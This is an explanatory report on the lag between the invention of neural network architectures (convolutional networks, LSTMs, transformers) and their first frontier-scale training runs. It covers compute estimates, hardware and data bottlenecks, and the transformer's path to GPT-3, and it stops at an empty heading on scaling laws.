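# How long past neural network architectures took to reach frontier-scale training

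## How is the time from invention to frontier scale measured?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies and their order, fixed before training. Researchers have tried many architectures, but only a few have been used in the largest AI systems. For those few, the time between the first small experiment and the first very large model ranged from months to decades. People who argue about the future of AI use these times as evidence of how much warning the world would get before a lab trained a better architecture at full scale. The length of each period depends on which events mark its start and end, and on how large a model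 has to be to count.

### Parameters, layers and training runs

Parameters start as random numbers. A training run feeds the network a huge set of examples, measures how wrong each output is, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is usually to predict the next token.

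The size of a run is its training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, a rule of thumb gets close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running the network forward takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This matches the estimate from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models going back to 1950.

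The numbers pass through the network in layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before it. Four kinds of layer make up most well-known architectures:

- A convolutional layer slides one small set of parameters across the whole input, so it applies the same test to every patch of an image. This is cheap and suits pictures, where an edge is an edge wherever it appears. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, though, so information from distant parts of the image combines only after several layers.
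- A recurrent layer reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. The memory after step t is a function of the memory after step t−1 and the new input. In the classic form each step has to wait for the one before, so extra chips do little to speed up the reading of a single sequence.
- An attention layer computes, for every position in a sequence, how much weight to give to the other positions, and then mixes their information in those proportions. A sequence of n positions needs on the order of n² weights, so doubling the length quadruples the work. A chip can compute all the weights at once.
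- A feed-forward layer handles each position separately: it multiplies the numbers there by a table of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second table. It moves no information between positions, but it often holds most of a model's parameters.

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's large language models, alternates attention and feed-forward layers.

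### Four dates for one invention

At least four dates can stand for the arrival of an architecture, and arguments about lags often slide from one to another.

- The first paper: someone describes the full design and tests it.
- The first convincing result at scale: the design beats a strong existing one, with a lot of data, at a task that people outside the subfield care about.
- The first frontier run: a lab uses the design in a training run that is among the largest in the world by compute at the time of its release.
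- Use by most leading labs: the majority of top developers build their main models on it.

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in June 2017. The transformer's first frontier run is usually considered to be OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, which gives 35 months. Counting to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 instead gives 65 months, but that release marks when the public noticed and doesn't really fit any of the four dates.

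The date of the first convincing result is a judgment call, somewhere in 2018 or 2019. It is also unclear when most leading labs had adopted the architecture, but 2022 is a fair guess. The choice of GPT-3 as the end point is debatable too. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) list every model they could find above 10^23 FLOP, and the first language model on the list is Google's Meena, released a few months before GPT-3 in 2020. Using Meena instead would shorten the measured time by those few months, which is small compared with the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

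The first frontier run is the most important end point for warning time, because that is when a new design is first trained with the most compute available. Use by most leading labs is probably the better end point for studying economic effects. In this report, "lag" without further qualification means the time from the first paper to the first frontier run.

The starting date is also open to dispute, because most architectures build on earlier ideas. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network in September 2014, almost three years before the transformer. GPT-3 came five years and eight months after that. The case for counting from 2017 instead is that the earlier network still read its input step by step, and the transformer was new in dropping recurrence altogether. That is a good reason if an architecture means the whole design,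 but the longer figure seems fairer for measuring how long a good idea can go unexploited.

### Where the frontier lies

Calling a run "among the largest in the world" requires a cut-off. Epoch AI currently counts a model as a frontier model if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it came out, but in June 2026 its documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025), still gave the cut-off as the top ten. A model that ranked seventh at release counts as a frontier model only under the top-ten rule, so anyone comparing lags from different analyses has to check which rule each one used.

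A ranking makes more sense than a fixed compute threshold because the frontier moves so fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: fourfold to sixfold), which means it doubles every 5.2 months. For the top five models, the increase over the whole period is about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI also uses a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP for what it calls large-scale models. In 2017 only two models were above it, and the largest training runs now use about 5,000 times that much compute.

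The scale a new architecture must reach keeps rising. On trend, a run big enough for the top five in one year is 125 times too small three years later. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has also grown, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Every lag includes some months of training after the lab had decided to use the architecture.

Sources disagree on the largest known training run. Epoch AI names xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In October 2026, the New York Times published a higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports as nearly an octillion (10^27) operations, compared with 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018. Astra's chip count is at least consistent with a very large run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,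 called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | above 10^23 | Rahman and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | above 10^23 | Rahman and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
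| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | The New York Times, via Parekh |

The last three rows don't fit the fivefold trend well. If the largest run had kept growing at that rate after Grok 3 came out in February 2025, it would have reached about 6 × 10^27 by September 2026, several times the figure for Astra. Growth at the very top may have slowed, Grok 3 may have been far above the trend when it came out, or the largest runs may no longer be public.

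The model trained with the most compute is not always the most capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives one example, counting only the final training run and not the experiments before it. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and often far less, according to a report in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If so, several of the most capable models probably fall outside the top five by compute. A new architecture could therefore be in wide use in such a model before anyone used it in a frontier-scale run.

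### The overall frontier and the frontier of a field

AI systems for different jobs train at very different scales. The two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017 were DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go and used convolutional layers. They used over ten times more compute than any earlier model, and no other game-playing model appears among the 81 large-scale models that Rahman and colleagues had found by April 2024. Of those 81, 69 were language models. Among vision models that recognise images rather than generate them, only ViT-22B came near the overall frontier.

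An architecture can take over image generation completely and still have no lag to measure in the strict sense, because it never gets a frontier-scale training run. Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by about the middle of 2025, and none of them was an image generator. One reference point in its search was the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, whose reported training compute was under 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

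The time to frontier scale for an image architecture needs two end points, one set by the largest training runs in its own field and the other by the largest runs in any field. The first is a better measure of whether the design works and whether specialists trust it, while the second is a better measure of whether anyone will spend the largest sums on it, which also depends on how much money there is in the field.

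### How far to trust the compute figures

Only some developers publish their training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI estimates it from whatever they disclose. Parameters and training tokens go into a formula like the one for Llama. Compute can also be estimated from the number of chips and the training time, as in a rough estimate for Anthropic's Mythos model in *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong. About 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform roughly 4 × 10^20 operations a second, so three months at 40% utilisation comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The chip count and utilisation are assumptions, and the result is proportional to each. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that this does not contradict McCandlish, who spoke of "most" Claude models, which leaves room for Mythos and its sibling Fable to have used more.

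When a developer gives neither set of details, Epoch AI has inferred compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and estimates the new model's compute from its score. It then takes the median of these estimates. To check the method, its researchers left out known models one at a time and predicted their compute. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

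Estimating training compute from benchmark scores assumes that every model needs about the same compute to reach a given score. This is a serious weakness for dating architectures, because a better architecture reaches the same score with less compute, so the method overestimates the compute used. One of the models in the check was DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model (a design that uses only part of its parameters for each token). Its true compute was 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6 × 10^24. This is only one example, but the error is in the expected direction. For a related reason, Epoch AI chose not to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. The model was newer than those used to fit the curves, so its scores would have made its compute look too high.

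Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be in either direction, with a factor of 3 for "confident" records, 10 for "likely" and 30 for "speculative". Because the frontier grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, a factor of 10 about 17 months, and a factor of 30 just over two years. Ending a lag in a speculative record therefore makes a three-year figure very uncertain but has little effect on a twenty-year one.

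Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than errors in calculating compute, because a compute figure can't help date an architecture if nobody outside the lab knows what the architecture is. Leading labs mostly stopped publishing their designs in the early 2020s. OpenAI has not disclosed even the parameter count of GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. OpenAI did publish a chart of how its models' prediction error had fallen over the years, and Anthropic followed with its own in December 2026, but such charts don't show which layers the models used. Kaplan (2026) remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share this kind of data.

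Rahman and colleagues warn that labs may train large models without announcing them, and that nobody outside knows how many. For recent architectures, there may therefore have been a frontier run earlier than the first one on record. Recorded lags since about 2022 are better read as upper limits, at least where the compute estimate for the recorded frontier run is sound.

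## Why did convolutional networks and LSTMs wait decades?

In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima published a network with the main features of a convolutional network. It took 32 years for anyone to train one large enough to change how researchers did computer vision. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997, took about 19 years to reach one of the largest training runs of its day. Whether a new architecture would take as long today depends on what caused these two delays.

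### From the neocognitron to LeNet-5

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) proposes a model of how the brain recognises shapes, with two kinds of cell based on the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of the visual system. Each cell of the first kind responds to a small feature, such as a corner, in one patch of the image. These cells are arranged in planes, and all the cells in a plane have the same weights but take their input from different patches. Each cell of the second kind responds if any cell in a small group of the first kind does, so a feature can move a little without changing the result.

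A convolutional layer shares weights, applying the same set at every position in an image. This suits images because a feature can appear anywhere, and when an object moves, the pattern of responses moves with it. Sharing also reduces the number of parameters. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), Le Cun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories gave the first layer of their network four planes of 576 units, with each unit connected to a 5 × 5 patch. Sharing reduced the parameters in each plane from 14,976 to 26 (25 weights and a constant). A network with fewer parameters generally needs fewer examples to learn from.

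The neocognitron learned without labels. Fukushima showed it the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, and a local rule strengthened the input connections of the cells that responded most. It then told the five digits apart, even when they were distorted. With all ten digits, it worked only when Fukushima set the parameters just right. More cell planes would probably have helped, but the computer didn't have enough memory to simulate them.

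In 1989, Le Cun and colleagues kept the shared weights and trained the whole network by backpropagation on labelled examples. They used 7,291 handwritten digits from zip codes on US mail and 2,549 printed digits, and the network got 3.4% of the test digits wrong. Nearly every later convolutional network was trained this way, so 1989 is arguably a better starting date than 1980, and it shortens the wait to 23 years.

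Nine years later, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described LeNet-5, a network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. It misread 0.95% of the test digits, or 0.8% when the training set also included distorted copies of its digits. Banks were using it to read millions of cheques. LeCun and colleagues wrote that a network this complex would have needed several weeks of training in 1989, and more data than anyone had at the time.

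### AlexNet

Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers designed for video games, do many simple calculations at once. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network on one in 2004. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard trained convolutional networks three to four times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor (CPU). By 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues were training them 10 to 60 times faster than on a CPU, depending on the network.

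The next year, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in a contest based on ImageNet, a database of over 15 million labelled photographs. The contest used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Systems made five guesses per image, and an image counted as an error if all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports an error rate of 15.3% for the Toronto entry, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

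The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full 15 million images. One network trained on the contest images alone had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up's. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 GPUs with 3 GB of memory each. The network was too big for one GPU, so the team put half on each.

AlexNet and LeNet-5 are much alike. Both stack convolutional layers, with steps in between that reduce the resolution, and finish with fully connected layers. LeNet-5 has seven layers and AlexNet has eight. The big difference is that LeNet-5 has 60,000 parameters and AlexNet has 60 million.

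| Network | Year | Parameters | Training images | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs digit reader | 1989 | 2,578 | 9,840 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 3 days | Sun workstation |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 2–3 days | one 200 MHz processor |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 1.2 million | 4.6 × 10^17 | 5–6 days | two GPUs |

The compute figures are rough. They are based on six operations per connection instead of the usual six per parameter, because a convolutional layer uses each weight many times per image. Training time hardly changed in 23 years. Each team made its network about as large as it could train in a few days.

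The definition of a frontier run works badly for 1989, when few people trained neural networks and three days on a workstation may have been among the largest runs in the world. AlexNet is still the more useful end point, because the steep rise in compute began there. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) that training compute rose 300,000-fold in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

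### What held convolutional networks back

The table provides strong evidence that slow chips caused the delay. At the speed the 1998 server reached on LeNet-5, AlexNet would have taken more than a thousand years to train. Even at the processor's peak of about 400 million operations a second, training would have taken about 36 years.

Labelled data were also scarce. Until shortly before AlexNet, most labelled image sets held tens of thousands of pictures. When Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton began ImageNet in 2007, it estimated that students would need more than 18 years to label the images, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks that was only a couple of years old, cut this to two years. In a prologue and epilogue for a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and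 colleagues called Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient".

The evidence that missing training tricks caused the delay is weaker. The AlexNet paper ranks the rectified linear unit as the network's most important trick. It outputs max(0, x), where LeNet-5 used a smooth S-shaped curve, and in a small test network it cut the number of training steps needed to reach a given error sixfold. But the neocognitron's feature-detecting cells had applied the same function in 1980, so its invention doesn't explain the delay. Two other changes, a way of normalising each layer's outputs and a new way of reducing resolution, took 1.2 and 0.3 points off the error rate, which is small compared with AlexNet's margin of eight to eleven points over other methods. Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them, was new in 2012 and mattered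 more. The team reported substantial overfitting without it, meaning that the network did much worse on new images than on its training images. But more data also reduces overfitting, so dropout partly made up for a dataset that was still too small.

Rival methods worked about as well on the problems researchers could study at the time. On LeCun and colleagues' digits, support vector machines, which separate classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin, had error rates between 0.8% and 1.4% with no built-in knowledge about images. A standard one needed over thirty times as much arithmetic per digit as LeNet-5, but a version with 1.1% error needed close to the same amount as LeNet-5. In 2000, researchers had no strong reason to pick the neural network over a support vector machine, and the difference between them became clear only with a much larger dataset. Support vector machines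 won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, according to Understanding AI, and the second winner barely improved on the first.

Interest in neural networks was low. Around 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. But low interest alone can't explain much of the delay, because the wait was short once the data and hardware existed. Li's group published ImageNet in 2009, Nvidia released the GTX 580 in late 2010, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition less than two years later. Low interest could have caused more delay earlier by slowing the work on data. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea of ImageNet too far, and Li recalls that people "did not believe in data". Nobody knows how much sooner researchers would have built such a dataset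 if interest had been higher, but it would have been very expensive before cheap online labour was available.

### How an LSTM keeps its memory

Recurrent networks had a defect that more computing power alone would not have fixed. To learn that a word matters 100 steps later, training has to pass the error signal back through all 100 steps, and a simple recurrent network multiplies the signal by some factor at each one. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.003% of the signal is left at the end, and if it is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold. Hochreiter analysed the problem in a 1991 diploma thesis under Schmidhuber, who calls it the "fundamental deep learning problem" in Serious Science.

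The remedy, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced, is a separate memory that the network changes mainly by addition. In the form that became standard, with input xₜ, output hₜ and memory cₜ at step t, the equations are:

- Forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
- Input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
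- New content: gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)
- Memory: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- Output: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

W, U and b are parameters. The function σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, so each gate is a list of fractions. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate sets how much new content to add, and the output gate sets how much of the memory to show to the rest of the network.

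The memory equation is the one that matters for training, because going back one step along the memory multiplies the error signal only by fₜ. The network can learn to hold fₜ close to 1 for as long as it needs a piece of information. With fₜ at 0.99, more than a third of the signal survives 100 steps. The 1997 version had no forget gate, which amounts to fixing fₜ at 1, so the signal along this path didn't shrink. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that the network could learn links across more than 1,000 steps.

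### From artificial tests to Google Translate

Those experiments used artificial data, and the 1997 design was still incomplete. Its memory could only add, so on a long unbroken stream the contents could grow until the network stopped working. In 1999, Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate, which lets the network clear its memory. The design then hardly changed. In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015), Klaus Greff and colleagues compared it with eight variants in 5,400 training runs. No variant was significantly better, and removing the forget gate was among the most harmful changes.

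Speech recognition was the first large field where LSTMs beat other methods. In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues published connectionist temporal classification, a training method that needs only a recording and its transcript, so nobody has to mark by hand where each sound begins and ends. By 2013 Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Geoffrey Hinton had trained an LSTM to a 17.7% error rate on TIMIT, a standard test of recognising speech sounds, which was the best result at the time. Google put LSTMs into its voice search in 2015.

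Translation followed quickly. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google used one LSTM to convert an English sentence into a fixed-size list of numbers and a second to generate the French translation from it. Five such models together scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. A phrase-based system, the established method, scored 33.3 by piecing translations together from a table of short matched phrases. Each LSTM model had 384 million parameters and took about ten days to train on eight GPUs. Google's production system of September 2016 used eight LSTM layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation, connected by attention. A basic version took about six days to train on 96 GPUs. Human raters found about 60% fewer errors in the system's translations than in those of the phrase-based system it replaced.

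The 2016 system is the best candidate for the LSTM's first frontier run, which makes the wait nineteen years, or seventeen counting from the introduction of the forget gate.

LSTMs waited for somewhat different reasons than convolutional networks. A lack of data can't have been the main obstacle in translation, because phrase-based systems had been learning from millions of paired sentences for years. In speech, LSTMs faced much stronger competition than convolutional networks had in vision. Engineers had spent decades refining hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states, and they had little reason to switch to a network that had been shown to work only on artificial tasks.

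Later additions mattered more for LSTMs. The forget gate is part of the design itself, and connectionist temporal classification made ordinary transcripts usable as training data. Gers and colleagues had also suggested starting the forget gate nearly open, so that a new network keeps its memory by default, but this small fix took even longer to spread. In 2015 Rafal Jozefowicz, Wojciech Zaremba and Sutskever showed how much it helped and found that many researchers still left it out.

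Even so, chips probably account for most of the delay between 2006 and 2014. The 2014 translation model took ten days to train on eight GPUs, and GPUs in 2006 were many times slower and had far less memory.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of its day, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are the main example. Training them consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which CPUs do badly because all the data has to pass through one narrow channel to memory. Most of the specialised machines that companies and governments built in the 1980s suited logic programming, then the mainstream of AI research. GPUs happened to suit neural networks, though they were designed for other work. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to learn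 to recognise cats, and that a project a year later did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software was also a factor. Hooker notes that Lisp and Prolog, the popular AI languages of the time, were awkward for neural networks. LeCun and colleagues did write LeNet-5's software in a dialect of Lisp, but they had to build that dialect themselves.

The concern today is that chips have become more specialised. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. A new chip took two to three years and 30 to 80 million dollars to produce, so no company would build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the concern to transformers, and suggests that hardware built around them may be holding back text diffusion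 models, an alternative way of generating text.

The strongest objection to the hardware explanation is that nobody can rerun history with different chips, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. The history of neural networks shows that unsuitable chips can delay a good idea, but not that they can make a worse idea win permanently, since the better idea eventually won. Showing that would require a losing design that beats the winner on hardware built for the losing design, and capsule networks have not passed such a test.

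If GPUs were 10 to 60 times faster than CPUs for convolutional networks, as Cireşan and colleagues measured, and ordinary chips double in speed every two years, then the GPU advantage equals roughly seven to twelve years of chip improvement. That is a large part of the delay but not all of it. During the rest of that time, chips of every kind got faster and researchers collected data.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also direct hardware design, for instance by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common and so creating a market for them. Google did something close to this when it designed chips for neural networks after the networks had become useful to its business. This helps a network architecture that has already proved itself, but does little for one still at the stage the neocognitron had reached in 1980.

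The LSTM only partly fits the argument that architectures succeed when they suit the available hardware. Like other recurrent networks, it leaves much of a GPU's parallel capacity unused, yet it beat the established methods in speech and translation on GPUs. It then lost to the transformer, which suits GPUs better and also gets more accuracy from the same amount of compute. Because the transformer has both advantages, we can't tell from its success how much was due to the hardware.

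## How did the transformer get from a 2017 paper to GPT-3 in three years?

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system and trained the largest version in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. GPT-3 came out 35 months later with much the same layers and about 14,000 times the training compute. Slow chips explain most of the wait for convolutional networks but not much of this one, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which had been on sale since 2017. Researchers seem to have spent most of the time finding out that a language model keeps improving as it grows, with each good result making a larger run easier to pay for.

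### Attention in place of recurrence

An attention layer first multiplies the numbers at each position by three tables of parameters, which gives three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the positions, the layer's output is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions: one position's query times the other's key, item by item, added up. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. The last multiplication gives each position an average of all the values in those proportions.

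For example, a text might have three words, "cat", "slept" and "it", with queries and keys of four numbers. The query for "it" might be (2, 0, 2, 0), and the keys for the three words might be (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0). To keep the example short, each value is a single number: 10 for "cat", 0 for "slept" and 2 for "it".

- The scores are 4, 0 and 2.
- Dividing by √4 gives 2, 0 and 1.
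- Softmax turns these into the weights 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245.
- The output for "it" is 0.665 × 10 + 0.090 × 0 + 0.245 × 2 ≈ 7.1.

The result for "it" consists mostly of information from "cat". Training finds parameters that produce useful queries and keys. Attention divides the scores by √d_k because they tend to grow with the length of the query and key lists. When one score is far above the rest, softmax gives it nearly all the weight, and almost no error signal gets through.

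The 2017 model ran eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer. The heads have separate parameters, so they can pick out different relations between words. The formula ignores word order, so the model also adds a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

An LSTM has to read a text word by word, but in an attention layer no position's output depends on another position's output from the same layer, so a GPU can compute all the outputs in a few matrix multiplications. For next-word prediction, the layer gives later positions zero weight by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, so one pass over a text of 1,000 tokens trains the model on about 1,000 predictions. The finished model still has to write text one token at a time.

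Attention also links any two positions in a single step, so information does not have to pass through a long chain of steps. For n positions with d numbers each, an attention layer takes on the order of n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². Attention's operation count grows faster with length but is lower on short texts. At 50 words and 512 numbers per word, attention needs about a tenth as many operations.

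The 2017 paper already showed the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. On English to French translation, the transformer scored 41.8 on BLEU after 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Google's 2016 translation system, the LSTM's first frontier run, had scored 39.9 with six times as much compute. A group of these models had scored 41.2 with nearly fifty times the transformer's compute. Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that all the experiments in the transformer paper took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

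### Nine models in three years

| Model | Released | Developer | Parameters | Training text | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (largest) | June 2017 | Google | 213 million | up to 36 million sentence pairs | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | OpenAI | 117 million | about 7,000 books | 8 × 10^19 |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | Google | about 350 million | Wikipedia and books | 5.3 × 10^20 |
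| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | 9 × 10^19 per pass over the data |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | 174 GB, mostly web pages | 8 × 10^21 |
| T5-11B | October 2019 | Google | 11 billion | 750 GB of web pages | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Meena | January 2020 | Google | 2.6 billion | 40 billion words of conversation | above 10^23 |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion | similar to Megatron-LM | 1.6 × 10^22 |
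| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly web pages | 3.1 × 10^23 |

The compute figures for BERT, T5 and GPT-3 come from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI based the GPT-1 figure on eight GPUs running for a month. OpenAI never said how many passes GPT-2 made through its data, so only the compute for one pass is easy to work out. The Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG figures come from applying the six-operations rule to the published training schedules, and Meena's lower bound comes from Rahman and colleagues.

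From the 2017 translation model to GPT-3, training compute doubled about every two and a half months, roughly twice as fast as frontier compute has grown since 2020. The transformer started on eight GPUs, so it had to grow faster than the frontier to catch up. Parameters and compute didn't rise together, though. Meena had fewer parameters than Turing-NLG but used at least six times as much compute, because Google trained it on the same conversations more than a hundred times.

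### Pre-training on raw text

The 2017 model learned from sentences that people had translated, so a model a hundred times larger would soon have run short of examples. A model can learn to predict the next word from ordinary text, without translations or labels. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned to predict the next word in thousands of books (a stage known as pre-training), then trained briefly on a small labelled dataset for each task. Google's BERT followed four months later and learned to fill in hidden words instead.

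Pre-training was older than the transformer. Brown and colleagues cite work from 2015 that pre-trained recurrent networks on text. The first year of the lag, about a third of the total, was therefore spent combining two ideas that already existed in June 2017. Somebody could probably have done this sooner, although it's easy to think so in hindsight.

OpenAI next dropped the labelled data. GPT-2 had to answer questions with no training on the task, and it got about 4% right on Natural Questions, a test made from real Google searches. GPT-3 got 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% when the prompt contained some. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of the model, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, and found that the benefit of examples in the prompt often grew with size. Learning from those examples, the skill that made GPT-3 famous, was therefore weak in the smaller models that a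 lab could cheaply try first, which made a 175-billion-parameter run hard to justify in advance.

### Text and software

Text was not much of an obstacle. Common Crawl, a non-profit, had been publishing copies of a large part of the web for years. For GPT-3, OpenAI took 41 of its monthly copies from 2016 to 2019, totalling 45 terabytes of compressed text. It trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled its hand-picked collections and removed near-duplicates, leaving 570 GB. GPT-2 had used 40 GB, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). *mT5* (2020) describes C4, Google's dataset for T5, as about 750 GB of English text. C4 came from a single month of Common Crawl. In 2017, any lab could probably have obtained as much text as GPT-3 used after a few months of filtering.

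Software was a more serious problem. A V100 with 32 GB of memory could train a transformer of up to about 1.2 billion parameters, so a model much larger than GPT-2 had to be split across several chips. Google published two tools for this in 2018, GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow, but users had to rewrite their models and rely on custom compilers still in development. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary et al., 2019) showed that adding a few lines to an ordinary transformer program was enough.

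In a feed-forward layer with parameter tables A and B, Megatron-LM gives each GPU some of the columns of A and the matching rows of B. Each GPU can then apply the non-linear function to its own share without waiting for the others, and a single exchange adds up their partial sums. Splitting A by rows would have needed an exchange before the non-linear function, because applying the function to partial sums and then adding gives the wrong result. Attention is simpler to split, since each GPU can take some of the heads. A transformer layer needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Together, 512 GPUs ran at about three quarters of the speed of 512 working separately.

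Shoeybi and colleagues also solved a problem that had looked like a limit of the architecture. Other researchers had found that BERT got worse when enlarged beyond about 340 million parameters. The cause was where each layer normalised its values. After the team moved that step, models improved steadily with size up to 3.9 billion parameters.

Developing such tools takes little training compute but a lot of hardware. Barnett lists ZeRO, a Microsoft method for spreading a model over many chips, as needing almost no FLOP but a cluster about 600 times as powerful as the eight GPUs used for the transformer paper. Only a few organisations could do that work. But GPT-2 came out in February 2019, Megatron-LM in September and T5 in October, so software probably delayed the transformer by months rather than years. Part of that delay was also due to a lack of demand, because nobody needs to split a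 model that fits on one chip.

### The scaling laws and their correction

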